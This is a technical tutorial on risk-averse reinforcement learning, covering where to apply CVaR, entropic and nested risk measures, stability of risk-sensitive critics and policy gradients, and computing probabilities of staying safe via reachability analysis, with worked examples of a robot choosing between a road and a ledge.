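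How much the inconsistency matters is debatable. A robot that follows its original program carries out the plan, so the problem arises only if the robot or its owner replans along the way. Cacciamani and colleagues argue that the starting date deserves its special status in budgeting because that is when people make the plan. Consistency also depends on the formulation. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a static measure has more than one valid set of dynamic equations, and that a policy can be consistent under one set but not another. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested measures under which a given policy is consistent, provided no other policy uniformly beats it.

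A more practical objection to the plan itself is that the robot stops accounting for risk after losing its cargo, although a fall would do as much damage as before. The running total preserves this behaviour, so static CVaR is a poor choice for an owner who dislikes it.

### A popular shortcut that fails

Many researchers tried to avoid the running total by carrying the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from the adversary form of CVaR. If p(s) is the probability of next state s, the adversary replaces it with ζ(s), which can be at most p(s)/α, and

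CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) × CVaR at level αζ(s)/p(s) of X from s

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this formula is correct for a fixed policy but can fail when an algorithm uses it to choose a policy. In the true problem, the designer commits to a policy before the adversary responds. The algorithm instead finds the best action separately for each risk level, which in effect lets the policy respond to the adversary.

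Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 0.5. One state always returns 10. In the other, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of runs all return 0. The gamble gives −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4. It assumes an adversary that puts weight 0.6 on the state with the choice, and at that weight the two actions tie, so an algorithm could choose the gamble.

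A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix the error, which comes from the order of the maximisation over policies and the minimisation over the adversary's weights. The result contradicts optimality claims for a widely used 2015 method by Chow and co-authors and for several methods built on it. Engineers had already applied the approach to motion planning for automated vehicles. A published decomposition of EVaR is worse, because it can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. The decomposition of VaR works because it maximises over the adversary's weights instead of minimising, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter.

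For static CVaR, the sound replacement is the running total, which this error does not affect. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* offers further dynamic equations for static measures, but leaves efficient solution methods to later work. Another option is a risk measure that decomposes exactly.

### Entropic risk over the whole run

Entropic risk breaks down exactly because the exponential of a sum is a product. If G is the return from the next state onwards,

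Ent_β(r + γG) = Ent_β(r + γ Ent_βγ(G))

where the inner term is the entropic risk of G from the next state. Without discounting, the level stays at β, so static and nested entropic risk are identical and the agent needs no running total. With discounting, the exact recursion needs a level of βγᵗ at step t. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) analyses the common simplification of keeping β fixed. For a risk-averse agent the resulting value is too low, so the error is on the cautious side, but the worst-case bound on it grows with the horizon.

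*Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) addresses the undiscounted case, since many robot tasks and games end and there is no natural reason to discount them. Its Q-learning algorithm uses samples to find the best policy for entropic risk, which depends only on the current state. The algorithm also handles EVaR by learning values for several β at once and choosing the best β. The paper proves that the algorithm converges and confirms this on small tabular problems.

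The entropic score of the total reward can be minus infinity if β is too high. Suppose each failed attempt at the road gave a reward of −1. The average total would be only −4, but each further failure multiplies the probability of a run by 0.8 and its exponential penalty by e^β. The entropic score is minus infinity once the product of these factors reaches 1, which happens at a β of about 0.223. EVaR remains finite because its search includes smaller values of β.

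### Inside the Bellman backup

Nested risk replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a risk measure:

V(s) = ρ(r + γV(s′))

The equation dates from 2010. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) adapted sample-based learning to it, proved convergence and tried the method on a transportation problem. The agent avoids actions whose next step could go badly. Its preferences never reverse during a run, and the best action depends only on the current state. But the score is hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* acknowledges. In the two-step example, a nested CVaR of 2 at the 20% level describes 4% of runs.

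Static CVaR gives the adversary one distortion of the probabilities for the whole run, while nested CVaR gives it a new one at every step. In the two-step example, the adversary can make a double loss five times as likely under static CVaR and 25 times as likely under nested CVaR.

The resulting pessimism does not always make the robot safer. Suppose α = 0.5 and the discount factor is just below 1. An attempt at the road fails with probability 0.8, so the worst half of outcomes is all failures. The Bellman equation becomes V(J) = γV(J), which gives the road a value of 0, as though the robot would never get through. The robot therefore takes the ledge, which scores about 4. Under static CVaR at the same level, the road scores about 6 and the ledge about 4, so the robot takes the road.

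A nested level needs to be milder than a static one, by an amount that depends on the length of the run. To match the static scores in the opening example, the nested level would have to be 0.33 for two steps and 0.53 for ten.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, train agents on this objective without a model of the environment. Their CVaR agent learns two quantities for each action: a VaR, which it updates quickly, and a CVaR, which it updates slowly using the current VaR as the threshold. They average over the agent's own random choices because including them in the risk measure would make exploration appear risky.

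In two grid worlds, the CVaR agent learned the longer, safer paths at α = 0.1. In a simulated lunar landing with random rewards on the right, the researchers chose α = 0.9 from three candidates. The CVaR agent kept to the left more often than a risk-neutral agent but performed slightly worse overall. Outside the grid worlds, performance fell when α was too small. The researchers suspect that strong risk aversion hindered exploration. Caution compounding over hundreds of steps may also have contributed.

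### As unequal weights on learning errors

A learning agent compares what it expected with what it got. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It is positive after a pleasant surprise and negative after an unpleasant one. Ordinary learning moves V(s) by a small multiple of δ. A rule from 2002, which Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, include as a special case of their framework, weights the two kinds of surprise differently:

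V(s) ← V(s) + η(1 − κ)δ if δ > 0

V(s) ← V(s) + η(1 + κ)δ if δ < 0

Here η is the learning rate and κ lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral, and with κ > 0 it avoids actions whose outcomes tend to be worse than expected. The change takes a line or two of code.

At N, learning settles where the weighted surprises balance:

0.95(1 − κ)(10 − V) = 0.05(1 + κ)(V + 50)

so V = (7 − 12κ)/(1 − 0.9κ). The ledge scores 7 at κ = 0, 1.8 at κ = 0.5 and close to −50 as κ approaches 1. The road scores 6 at every κ, since without discounting a failed attempt produces no error and only successes move the estimate. The robot switches to the road at κ = 0.15. This rule therefore avoids the mistake that nested CVaR made, because it reduces the weight of good outcomes but never removes it.

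Weighting errors unequally is a way to learn a nested objective rather than a fourth kind of objective. Shen and colleagues show that transforming the errors amounts to applying a risk measure at each step, inside the backup. For the rule above, the measure is the expectile, and Luo and Delage use this equivalence to train their second agent. Their expectile level α corresponds to κ = 1 − 2α, so their level of 0.05 in the grid worlds gives worse-than-expected outcomes 19 times the weight of better-than-expected ones. In the lunar landing task, the expectile agent's worst fifth of landings were better on average than the risk-neutral agent's, and the expectile agent was easier to tune than the CVaR agent.

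Other ways of weighting the error produce other risk measures. Su and colleagues update the value by η(1 − exp(−βδ)), which gives entropic risk. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes another smooth rule that makes stronger updates for negative errors.

One drawback is that κ has no direct meaning for an owner. Another is that an error in the critic can make δ negative even when nothing bad happened, so early in training the agent may be avoiding its own estimation errors.

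### In a constraint

The last option leaves the reward risk-neutral and puts the risk measure on a separate cost C:

maximise E[return] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

Since C is a cost, CVaR here is the average of the highest fraction α of its values. The agent avoids high-cost runs but can still take risks with the reward. The designer sets a limit d without having to decide how much reward a collision is worth.

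A policy that meets a limit on the average cost can still exceed that limit in most runs. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent takes two steps. At each step it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay still. Under a limit of 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an average cost of 1.8, but 81% of its runs cost 2.

Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from stored experience and pays the policy a bonus for staying random enough to explore. One critic estimates future reward. A second, the safety critic, estimates both the mean and the variance of the future cost, with a separate network for each. If the cost has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, its CVaR follows directly:

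Γ = mean + k × standard deviation

where k is 1.75 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0.19 at α = 0.9. The policy maximises the reward estimate minus wΓ, plus the exploration bonus. The weight w rises while Γ exceeds d and falls when it is below. The closed form for CVaR comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which applied it to the return and also gave the agent α as an input, so that a user could change the degree of caution after training.

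Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A simple robot had to reach a goal, at a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard and with a limit of 15 per run. They trained each algorithm three times and tested it on 300 runs:

| Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
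| CPO, average cost limited | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, average cost limited | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian is the closest comparison to Worst-Case SAC, since it differs mainly in having an ordinary safety critic. It met the limit on average safety cost, but the worst tenth of its runs exceeded nine times that limit. Only the most cautious version of Worst-Case SAC brought the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the six.

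The results also undermine the Gaussian assumption. With α = 0.1, the average cost over all runs is almost a tenth of the average in the worst tenth, so the other 90% of runs had almost no cost. If a policy has a cost of 14.3 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 9 instead of 14.3. The method met its limit in this test, but the formula can understate the tail it is meant to control. The constraint also allows the full budget d for future costs at every state, so it ignores costs the robot has already incurred.

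Later methods address some of these problems. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) notes that estimating CVaR directly from samples, the alternative to using a distributional critic, can become inaccurate when states have many dimensions. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports similar costs to Worst-Case SAC and higher rewards in most of its environments. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) drop the Gaussian assumption, learn the quantiles of the cost, and adjust the penalty weight according to the CVaR of the costs the agent actually incurs. Their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer set of benchmarks, and reduced cost by 19–63% in the tasks that limit a robot's speed.

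A CVaR constraint adds little when the cost is all or nothing. If a fall costs 1 and has probability p, the CVaR is p/α for any p up to α, so the constraint only requires that p not exceed αd, a limit the designer could impose directly. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.25, the robot may fall in 2.5% of runs, and it maximises its reward by choosing at random at J and taking the ledge half the time. CVaR is worth using when the size of the cost varies from run to run.

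### Choosing a placement

The choice depends mainly on when someone will judge the outcome. Most theoretical work groups unequal error weights with nested risk, but they have a separate row in the table here because they are much easier to add to existing code.

| Placement | The agent avoids | Use it when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of each step | uneven or costly steps | someone reviews results every period, or the task never ends | can penalise harmless patterns and miss clusters of bad steps |
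| Whole return | runs with a bad total | the task has a clear end and the owner must understand the score | needs the running total, except for undiscounted entropic risk |
| Bellman backup | bad outcomes at the next step | the agent replans often, or the model could be wrong at every step | caution compounds with the length of the run |
| Learning errors | actions that tend to disappoint | a simple change to an existing algorithm has to suffice | κ is hard to explain, and critic errors look like risk |
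| Constraint on a cost | runs with a high safety cost | safety has its own units and a defensible limit | depends on a good estimate of the tail of the cost |

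## Keeping value estimates stable during training

Engineers sometimes add a risk term to make an agent's values more stable. The term should reduce the spread of outcomes, since a risk-averse agent prefers actions with less variable results, but it can make the value estimates either more or less stable. Once the robot has switched to the road, the value is easy for its critic to estimate because every completed run returns 6. Before it switches, the robot has to learn from the rare runs that go badly, and a small number of runs gives a noisy estimate.

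Suppose the robot takes the ledge 20 times. The estimate of its average return has a standard deviation of 2.9. The estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 uses only the two worst runs, so it is +10 if the robot never falls (probability 0.36), −20 if it falls once (0.38) and −50 if it falls more than once (0.26). The true CVaR is −20, and the estimate's standard deviation is 23.5, eight times that of the average.

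### Learning from the worst episodes

Many risk-averse agents learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, works out for each one which change to the policy would make its actions more likely, and weights that change by how well the episode went. The standard version for CVaR, which Tamar and co-authors published in 2015, is

gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

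Here N is the number of episodes, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, q is the VaR of the batch, and ∇ log π is the change that makes an action more likely. With α = 0.05 and 200 episodes, the update uses only the ten worst episodes. None of the ten has a positive weight, so the update discourages the actions taken in them and never directly reinforces actions from good episodes.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". It is most severe when the lowest returns are all equal. Suppose the robot chooses the ledge half the time and α = 0.02. A batch of 200 runs has about five falls, each returning −50. The four worst runs then have the same return as the threshold q, so every weight is zero and the policy stops changing. About a hundred runs in the same batch took the road and returned 6, but the algorithm never uses them.

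Greenberg and colleagues used a maze to show how the gradient can vanish when an agent is trained on CVaR. Reaching the target earned 16 points, and each step subtracted 1, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route deducted an average of 32 points. The short route had the higher average return, and the long route had the better CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target and all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

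A larger batch doesn't help. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per update, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Increasing N reduces it further.

A return can be low because conditions were harsh or because the agent acted badly. A risk-averse agent should train under harsh conditions but still learn from the full range of its actions, including the successful ones. Greenberg and colleagues therefore combined two changes. The first, soft risk, starts training with α = 1 and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of updates. In the maze, which took 250 updates, the algorithm was still using about half of each batch at update 100. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions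 produce bad returns and generates them more often, for example by posting the guard more frequently. The algorithm gives those episodes less weight to correct for their extra frequency.

The agent learned the long route only when the sampler and soft risk were combined. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked the long route. With soft risk alone, it noticed the long route but preferred the short one, because most of its training was close to risk-neutral.

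A second test was a driving game in which the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. With α set to 0.01, the combined method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method had worse tail outcomes than an agent that ignored risk, so an unstable risk-averse algorithm can be less safe than a stable risk-neutral one.

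The sampler requires control over the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and possible on real roads if engineers choose when and where to collect data, but it is much harder when the source of risk is unknown.

### Using every episode

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, avoid discarding episodes without needing that control. They keep the whole batch and cut every return above a cap C down to C:

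maximise E[min(R, C)]

The agent still learns from good episodes how to reach the cap, but it gains nothing by exceeding it. If the cap C equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR. The proof splits the episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest. The worst fraction can contribute at most α times the best possible CVaR, and the remaining episodes can contribute at most C each. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any policy with an equally high capped average must reach them too.

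At the junction with α = 0.1, the best policy is the road and its VaR is 6. With a cap of 6, the ledge scores 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 50 = 3.2 and the road scores 6. With a cap above 8.95, the ledge again scores higher, since the robot gets credit for most of the +10. With a cap of −50 or lower, every run scores the same, so the robot learns nothing.

The right cap is unknown before training, so the algorithm moves it a little towards the VaR of each new batch. It also sets a floor for the cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, to keep the gradient from vanishing.

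Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the penalty for wandering had no 32-step limit. They trained each algorithm six times at α = 0.05. All six runs with return capping learned the long route, while none of the runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the goal. A stronger baseline applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, to the worst episodes only. Two of its runs learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never reached the goal. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the standard gradient learned to bet nothing, while return capping found a better policy.

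Training was sensitive to the choice of floor. In the mazes, a floor at the theoretically correct cap made the agent settle on the short route before it found the long one. A lower floor worked better because the agent was at first indifferent to the length of its path and explored more. In a lunar landing task, the do-nothing floor was unreliable, so the researchers used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead. Learning that policy took another 400,000 steps in the simulator.

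Another way to use the whole batch comes from Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. CVaR at level α is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so the objective can be written as a mixture of two equal quantities:

(1 − ω) CVaR_α + ω × (average of VaR over levels 0 to α)

The mixture keeps the agent's objective the same while letting a critic learn VaR from every step of every episode, because VaR of the whole return has a valid Bellman equation. In each episode, the algorithm starts from a random level below α and adjusts it as rewards arrive. An unexpectedly good reward lowers the level the agent needs from the rest of the episode, and a bad one raises it. The designer can reduce ω to zero late in training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient.

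The experiments compared the methods on a maze, a lunar landing task and a balancing task, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. At α = 0.1, the standard gradient method used just two of those 20 episodes and never learned the maze, while the new method quickly settled on the safe route. In the landing task, the new method was the only one whose agents almost always landed on the side without random rewards, and it had the highest CVaR. It is an open question whether the quantile part converges to the best policy from any starting point.

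In the same maze test, return capping did not find the safe route in every run, which seems to contradict its perfect record in 2025. The settings explain at least part of the difference. Luo and Delage set the cap to the VaR of the best policy, and Mead and colleagues had already found that a floor at this value works badly in mazes. The groups also used different training procedures. The comparison shows how much return capping depends on its settings, but is weak evidence that quantile gradients are better in general.

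Both of these methods are for policy gradients. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) fixes a related problem for algorithms that learn values. As the previous section explained, an agent can optimise CVaR by tracking b, the amount it still needs to reach a threshold. In the original formulation, the agent gets no reward until the end of the run, when it receives a penalty for any remaining shortfall. In a task with no fixed end, that penalty never arrives, so if an algorithm starts with every value at zero, each backup produces zero again and it learns nothing.

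Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

new reward = max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

Suppose the robot that may lose its cargo has a threshold of 6. If it loses the cargo, b rises from 6 to 106 and the robot receives −100 immediately rather than at the end. If it keeps the cargo and crosses the ledge, it receives 6, and the remaining 4 points are not counted. Without discounting, this is exactly the step-by-step reward that return capping uses with a cap of 6. Unlike return capping, the method of Muni and colleagues learns values for every threshold together and chooses the best threshold afterwards, so one training run produces a policy for every α.

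Muni and colleagues prove that each backup with the new reward multiplies the error in the values by at most the discount factor γ, from any bounded starting guess. In a grid world with craters, their Q-learning algorithm converged to the correct values after 50,000 iterations, and its agents entered fewer craters as α fell. They rounded b to a grid of 5,000 values, which introduces another error. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.01, their worst-case bound on the error in CVaR is 1,900 times the grid spacing, though the errors in their tests shrank steadily as the grid became finer. They tested the method only with tables of values, so its stability with neural networks is unknown.

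### Exponential values that overflow

Entropic risk uses every episode, but a critic cannot learn the entropic score by averaging the scores of single episodes. The logarithm and the exponential cancel on a single episode, so the average is just the risk-neutral value, which is 7 on the ledge. The usual solution is to learn the average of exp(−βG), where G is the return, and then take the logarithm.

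These exponentials quickly become too large or too small for a computer to store. The largest finite single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or e^88.7. With β = 1, the exponential exceeds this limit after 89 steps if the agent loses one point per step. If the agent gains one point per step, the exponential rounds to zero after about 104 steps. The entropic scores themselves, −89 and 104, are easy to store.

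The gradients are noisy well before that point. On the ledge with β = 0.1, a success contributes e⁻¹ = 0.37 to the average and a fall contributes e⁵ = 148. Falls make up 5% of runs but 96% of the average. With β = 1, a fall counts about 10²⁶ times as much as a success, so a single fall can undo what the critic has learned.

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, train the network to output the logarithm of the exponential value. Storing the logarithm is easy, but the gradient of the training error still contains exponentials. If the current output is x and the target is y, the gradient has the factor

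eˣ(eˣ − eʸ)

Factoring out the larger exponential gives e raised to the power x + max(x, y), times a number between −1 and 1. The method then subtracts a constant from the exponent and clips the result. If x = 1000 and y = 1001, the original factor is −0.63 × e²⁰⁰¹, which is too large for ordinary number formats. Subtracting 2001 from the exponent leaves −0.63, which has the right sign and a usable size.

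Granados and Pacheco tested this on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, with two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. The new critic learned the best policy with all four settings, compared with only one for a critic that stored the exponentials directly. In simulated swimming, running and walking tasks with a noisy region to avoid, their agent beat an earlier exponential method every time. Their agent did about as well as a method that penalises reward volatility, and better in the most complex task. The noise in these regions averaged zero, so the agent lost no reward on average by avoiding it, and the tests don't show how well it trades reward for safety. They also acknowledge that their changes may not stabilise training in every case.

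Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, avoid exponentials in the critic altogether. They use the adversary form of entropic risk, in which an adversary can choose any probabilities Q but pays for departing from the model P:

Ent_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) KL(Q, P) }

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The algorithm learns one model of the environment from experience and a second, pessimistic model that serves as the adversary. It then trains an ordinary critic on experience from the pessimistic model, with (1/β) ln(Q/P) added to each reward.

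At N with β = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.955. The adjusted reward is −50 + 10 ln(0.955/0.05) = −20.5 for a fall and 10 + 10 ln(0.045/0.95) = −20.5 for a success. Both outcomes therefore give the critic the same target, which is the ledge's entropic score. In this case the risk term removes the noise from the estimates, provided the two models are accurate. A model trained on data with no falls would give the ledge a score of 10.

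In three simulated robot tasks with noisy regions, Granados and colleagues found that their agents avoided the noise and got more reward than the risk-averse baselines, which included an exponential critic. Their method requires training two extra models, and errors in those models carry over into the critic's values.

Numerical tricks can't stabilize training when the objective has no finite value. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the exact conditions under which backups of the exponential value converge without discounting. On the earlier version of the road, where each failed attempt costs 1 point, each backup multiplies the error in the exponential value by 0.8e^β. Raising β therefore slows training before it makes training fail. A risk-neutral critic needs about three backups to halve its error, while the exponential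 critic needs six at β = 0.1 and 30 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.3, the error grows with every backup.

### Critics that learn quantiles

A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of the return instead of its average. A common version learns a set of quantiles, which are the returns that given fractions of runs fall below. The method for learning them is quantile regression. For a quantile at level τ, it works as follows:

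1. The critic starts with a guess.
2. The agent acts, and the algorithm forms a target: the reward plus the discounted value of one of the next state's quantiles.
3. If the target is above the guess, the guess rises by ητ, where η is the learning rate.
4. If the target is below the guess, the guess falls by η(1 − τ).

The guess settles where the two movements balance, with a fraction τ of targets below it. On the ledge, a guess of 0 for the 10% quantile rises by 0.1η after a success and drops by 0.9η after a fall. Successes are 19 times as common as falls, so the guess climbs to +10. For the 2% quantile, the steps are 0.02η and 0.98η, so the guess drops to −50.

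The size of each step doesn't depend on how far the target is from the guess. A fall to −50,000 would move it no further than a fall to −50, so one extreme outcome can't throw the critic off as it would an ordinary average. (Most implementations use smaller steps when the target is very close, which smooths the final approach.)

A critic with too few quantiles can miss a rare disaster. With five, at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every estimate settles at +10 and the ledge appears to be worth 10. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, two settle at −50 and the average is 6.25, close to the true 7. Even then, only two quantiles describe the worst 5% of runs. Quantiles estimated separately can also end up in the wrong order, with the 20% quantile above the 30% one. Luo and Delage prevent this by having the network output the lowest quantile and then a series of non-negative increases.

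### Lower quantiles and overestimation

Value-learning algorithms tend to overestimate because they pick the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. Suppose the road has a known value of 6, the ledge has a true value of 7, and the robot estimates the ledge's value from 20 runs. The estimate is 10 whenever no run ends in a fall. Averaged over many sets of 20 runs, the higher of the road's value and the ledge's estimate is 7.8, which is 0.8 too high. A Bellman backup copies this error into the value of every state that leads to J.

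One remedy for overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, as Granados and Pacheco do. Kuznetsov and co-authors introduced another in 2020, which uses a distributional critic and leaves out the highest quantiles when computing the target, so that lucky overestimates have less influence. If the critic estimates costs, the agent picks the lowest estimate and the error becomes underestimation, so the designer should leave out the lowest quantiles instead.

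This correction also makes the agent more risk-averse. Of the ledge's 32 quantiles, two are −50 and 30 are +10. Dropping the top three lowers the average from 6.25 to 5.86. The road's quantiles are all 6, so its value doesn't change, and the robot now takes the road. The correction was meant to fix an error in the critic, but it also penalises spread in outcomes. That may be welcome in a safety application, but a designer who also applies CVaR penalises the same risk twice.

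Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, added a risk penalty to a critic with 32 quantiles. A simulated car had to visit goals while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. The training loss was 90% ordinary quantile regression and 10% a penalty that applied when the CVaR of recent safety costs exceeded a limit. They tested each version on 100 episodes:

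| Version | Goals reached | Average violation cost | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 239 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Penalty on the average cost | 329 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Penalty on the CVaR of the cost | 448 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The CVaR version reached far more goals, but its average violation cost was no lower than that of the version with no penalty. The quantile loss hardly changed, so the risk term did not make the critic less accurate at predicting quantiles. The study uses quantile critics because they resist overestimation, but it does not compare predicted values with actual returns, so it can't show whether overestimation fell.

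The reason for the extra goals is unclear. Penalising the worst 10% of costs and the worst 5% gave identical results. Also, in the loss as Enwerem and colleagues write it, the penalty depends on stored costs rather than the critic's output, so it cannot directly change the critic's values.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of a language model

The same training problems can arise outside robotics. When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and each piece of text it produces is an action. A scoring program rates the finished reply, and that rating is the return. Toxic replies may be so rare that they hardly affect the average rating.

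A developer could maximise the CVaR of the rating instead. Soft risk would also suit this setting, since the model could first learn what a good reply is from whole batches and then focus on the worst replies.

A low score may reflect the prompt more than the reply. If ten prompts in a batch of 200 are so hostile that almost any reply scores badly, they fill the worst 5%, and the model learns nothing from its replies to the other 190. Errors in the scoring program also matter more in the tail. Suppose 1% of replies are toxic and the program wrongly gives another 1% equally low scores. Those errors affect 1% of the replies in the average objective but half of the replies in the worst 2%.

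### Symptoms and likely causes

When value estimates are unstable, an engineer can first freeze the policy and run it many times to find the cause. If the returns vary widely but the critic's estimates match their average or quantiles, the problem is the spread of outcomes. If the estimates don't match the returns, or keep changing while the distribution of returns stays the same, the problem is in the critic.

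| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The CVaR gradient is close to zero although some episodes succeed | the worst episodes all have the same return | start with a higher α, or cap returns instead of discarding episodes |
| The estimated CVaR jumps from batch to batch | too few episodes in the tail | larger batches, or a method that learns from every episode |
| The agent stops doing its task | it never learns from its successes, or α is too small | soft risk with harsher training conditions, or a higher α |
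| The agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral | the return cap is too high, or α fell too late in training | a lower floor for the cap, or more training at the final α |
| An exponential critic outputs infinity or only zeros | the exponentials are too large or too small to store | a critic that outputs logarithms, or a smaller β |
| Entropic values grow without limit even as logarithms | β is too high for a task without discounting | a smaller β, or EVaR |
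| Predicted values are consistently higher than actual returns | the agent keeps choosing overestimated actions | the lower of two critics, or a target without the top quantiles |
| A distributional critic shows no bad tail although failures occur | too few quantiles, or too few failures in the data | more quantiles at low levels, or more training under harsh conditions |

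## Computing the probability of staying safe from each state

Stochastic reachability analysis computes how likely the robot is to fail, given a known model such as the table for the junction. Unlike the score from a risk measure, this probability does not depend on a penalty for a fall.

If an event has probability p, and the reward is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The probability is therefore an expected reward, so we can compute it with value functions and Bellman backups.

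The probability of staying safe is the average of a payoff that is 1 if the system stays safe and 0 if it fails. This average determines the payoff's whole distribution, so a higher average always means a lower probability of failure. By contrast, a policy with a high average return can still occasionally produce very low returns.

### Staying safe for N steps

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) shows how to compute the probability of staying safe for systems that combine discrete modes with continuous quantities. Its running example is a building with a heater in each room, where only one heater can run at a time. The controller decides which room to heat, random disturbances change the temperatures, and the system is safe while every room stays within a set temperature range.

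Let A be the safe set, which contains every state outside the failure set. The indicator 1_A(s) is 1 if s is in A and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the indicators along a run gives

1_A(s₀) × 1_A(s₁) × … × 1_A(s_N)

The product is 1 if the robot is safe at every step and 0 if it ever enters the failure set, so its average is the probability of staying safe for N steps.

Averaging over every possible run would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the end. With n steps left, the robot's current state fixes the first factor. The average of the other factors depends only on the next state, because the process is Markov. So

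Safe₀(s) = 1_A(s)

Safeₙ(s) = 1_A(s) × max over actions of E[Safeₙ₋₁(s′)]

This is a Bellman backup that uses multiplication instead of adding a reward. For a fixed policy, the policy's action replaces the maximum over actions. Abate and colleagues prove that taking the best action at each step gives the highest possible probability of staying safe from every starting state at once. Such a policy exists if the number of actions is finite.

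The road from the junction never leads to F, so J has a value of 1 for any number of steps. N has a value of 0.95 whenever at least one step is left. A robot that tosses a coin each time it is at J stays safe with probability 1 over one step, 0.975 over two and 0.965 over three, and this probability tends to 0.958 as the number of steps grows. A horizon that is too short can make a dangerous action look safe, because after one step the robot may be on the ledge but has not yet had a chance to fall.

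Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the probability of staying safe under the worst policy. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, define safe sets for both cases. From J the minimum is 0.95 for two or more steps, so the robot stays safe in at least 95% of runs whatever actions it chooses. This minimum is useful when nobody has checked the policy, for example while an agent is still exploring.

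### Reaching a target

For a task with a target set T, the payoff is the largest indicator along the run, which is 1 if the robot visits T at least once. The recursion is

Reach₀(s) = 1_T(s)

Reachₙ(s) = 1 if s is in T, and otherwise the max over actions of E[Reachₙ₋₁(s′)]

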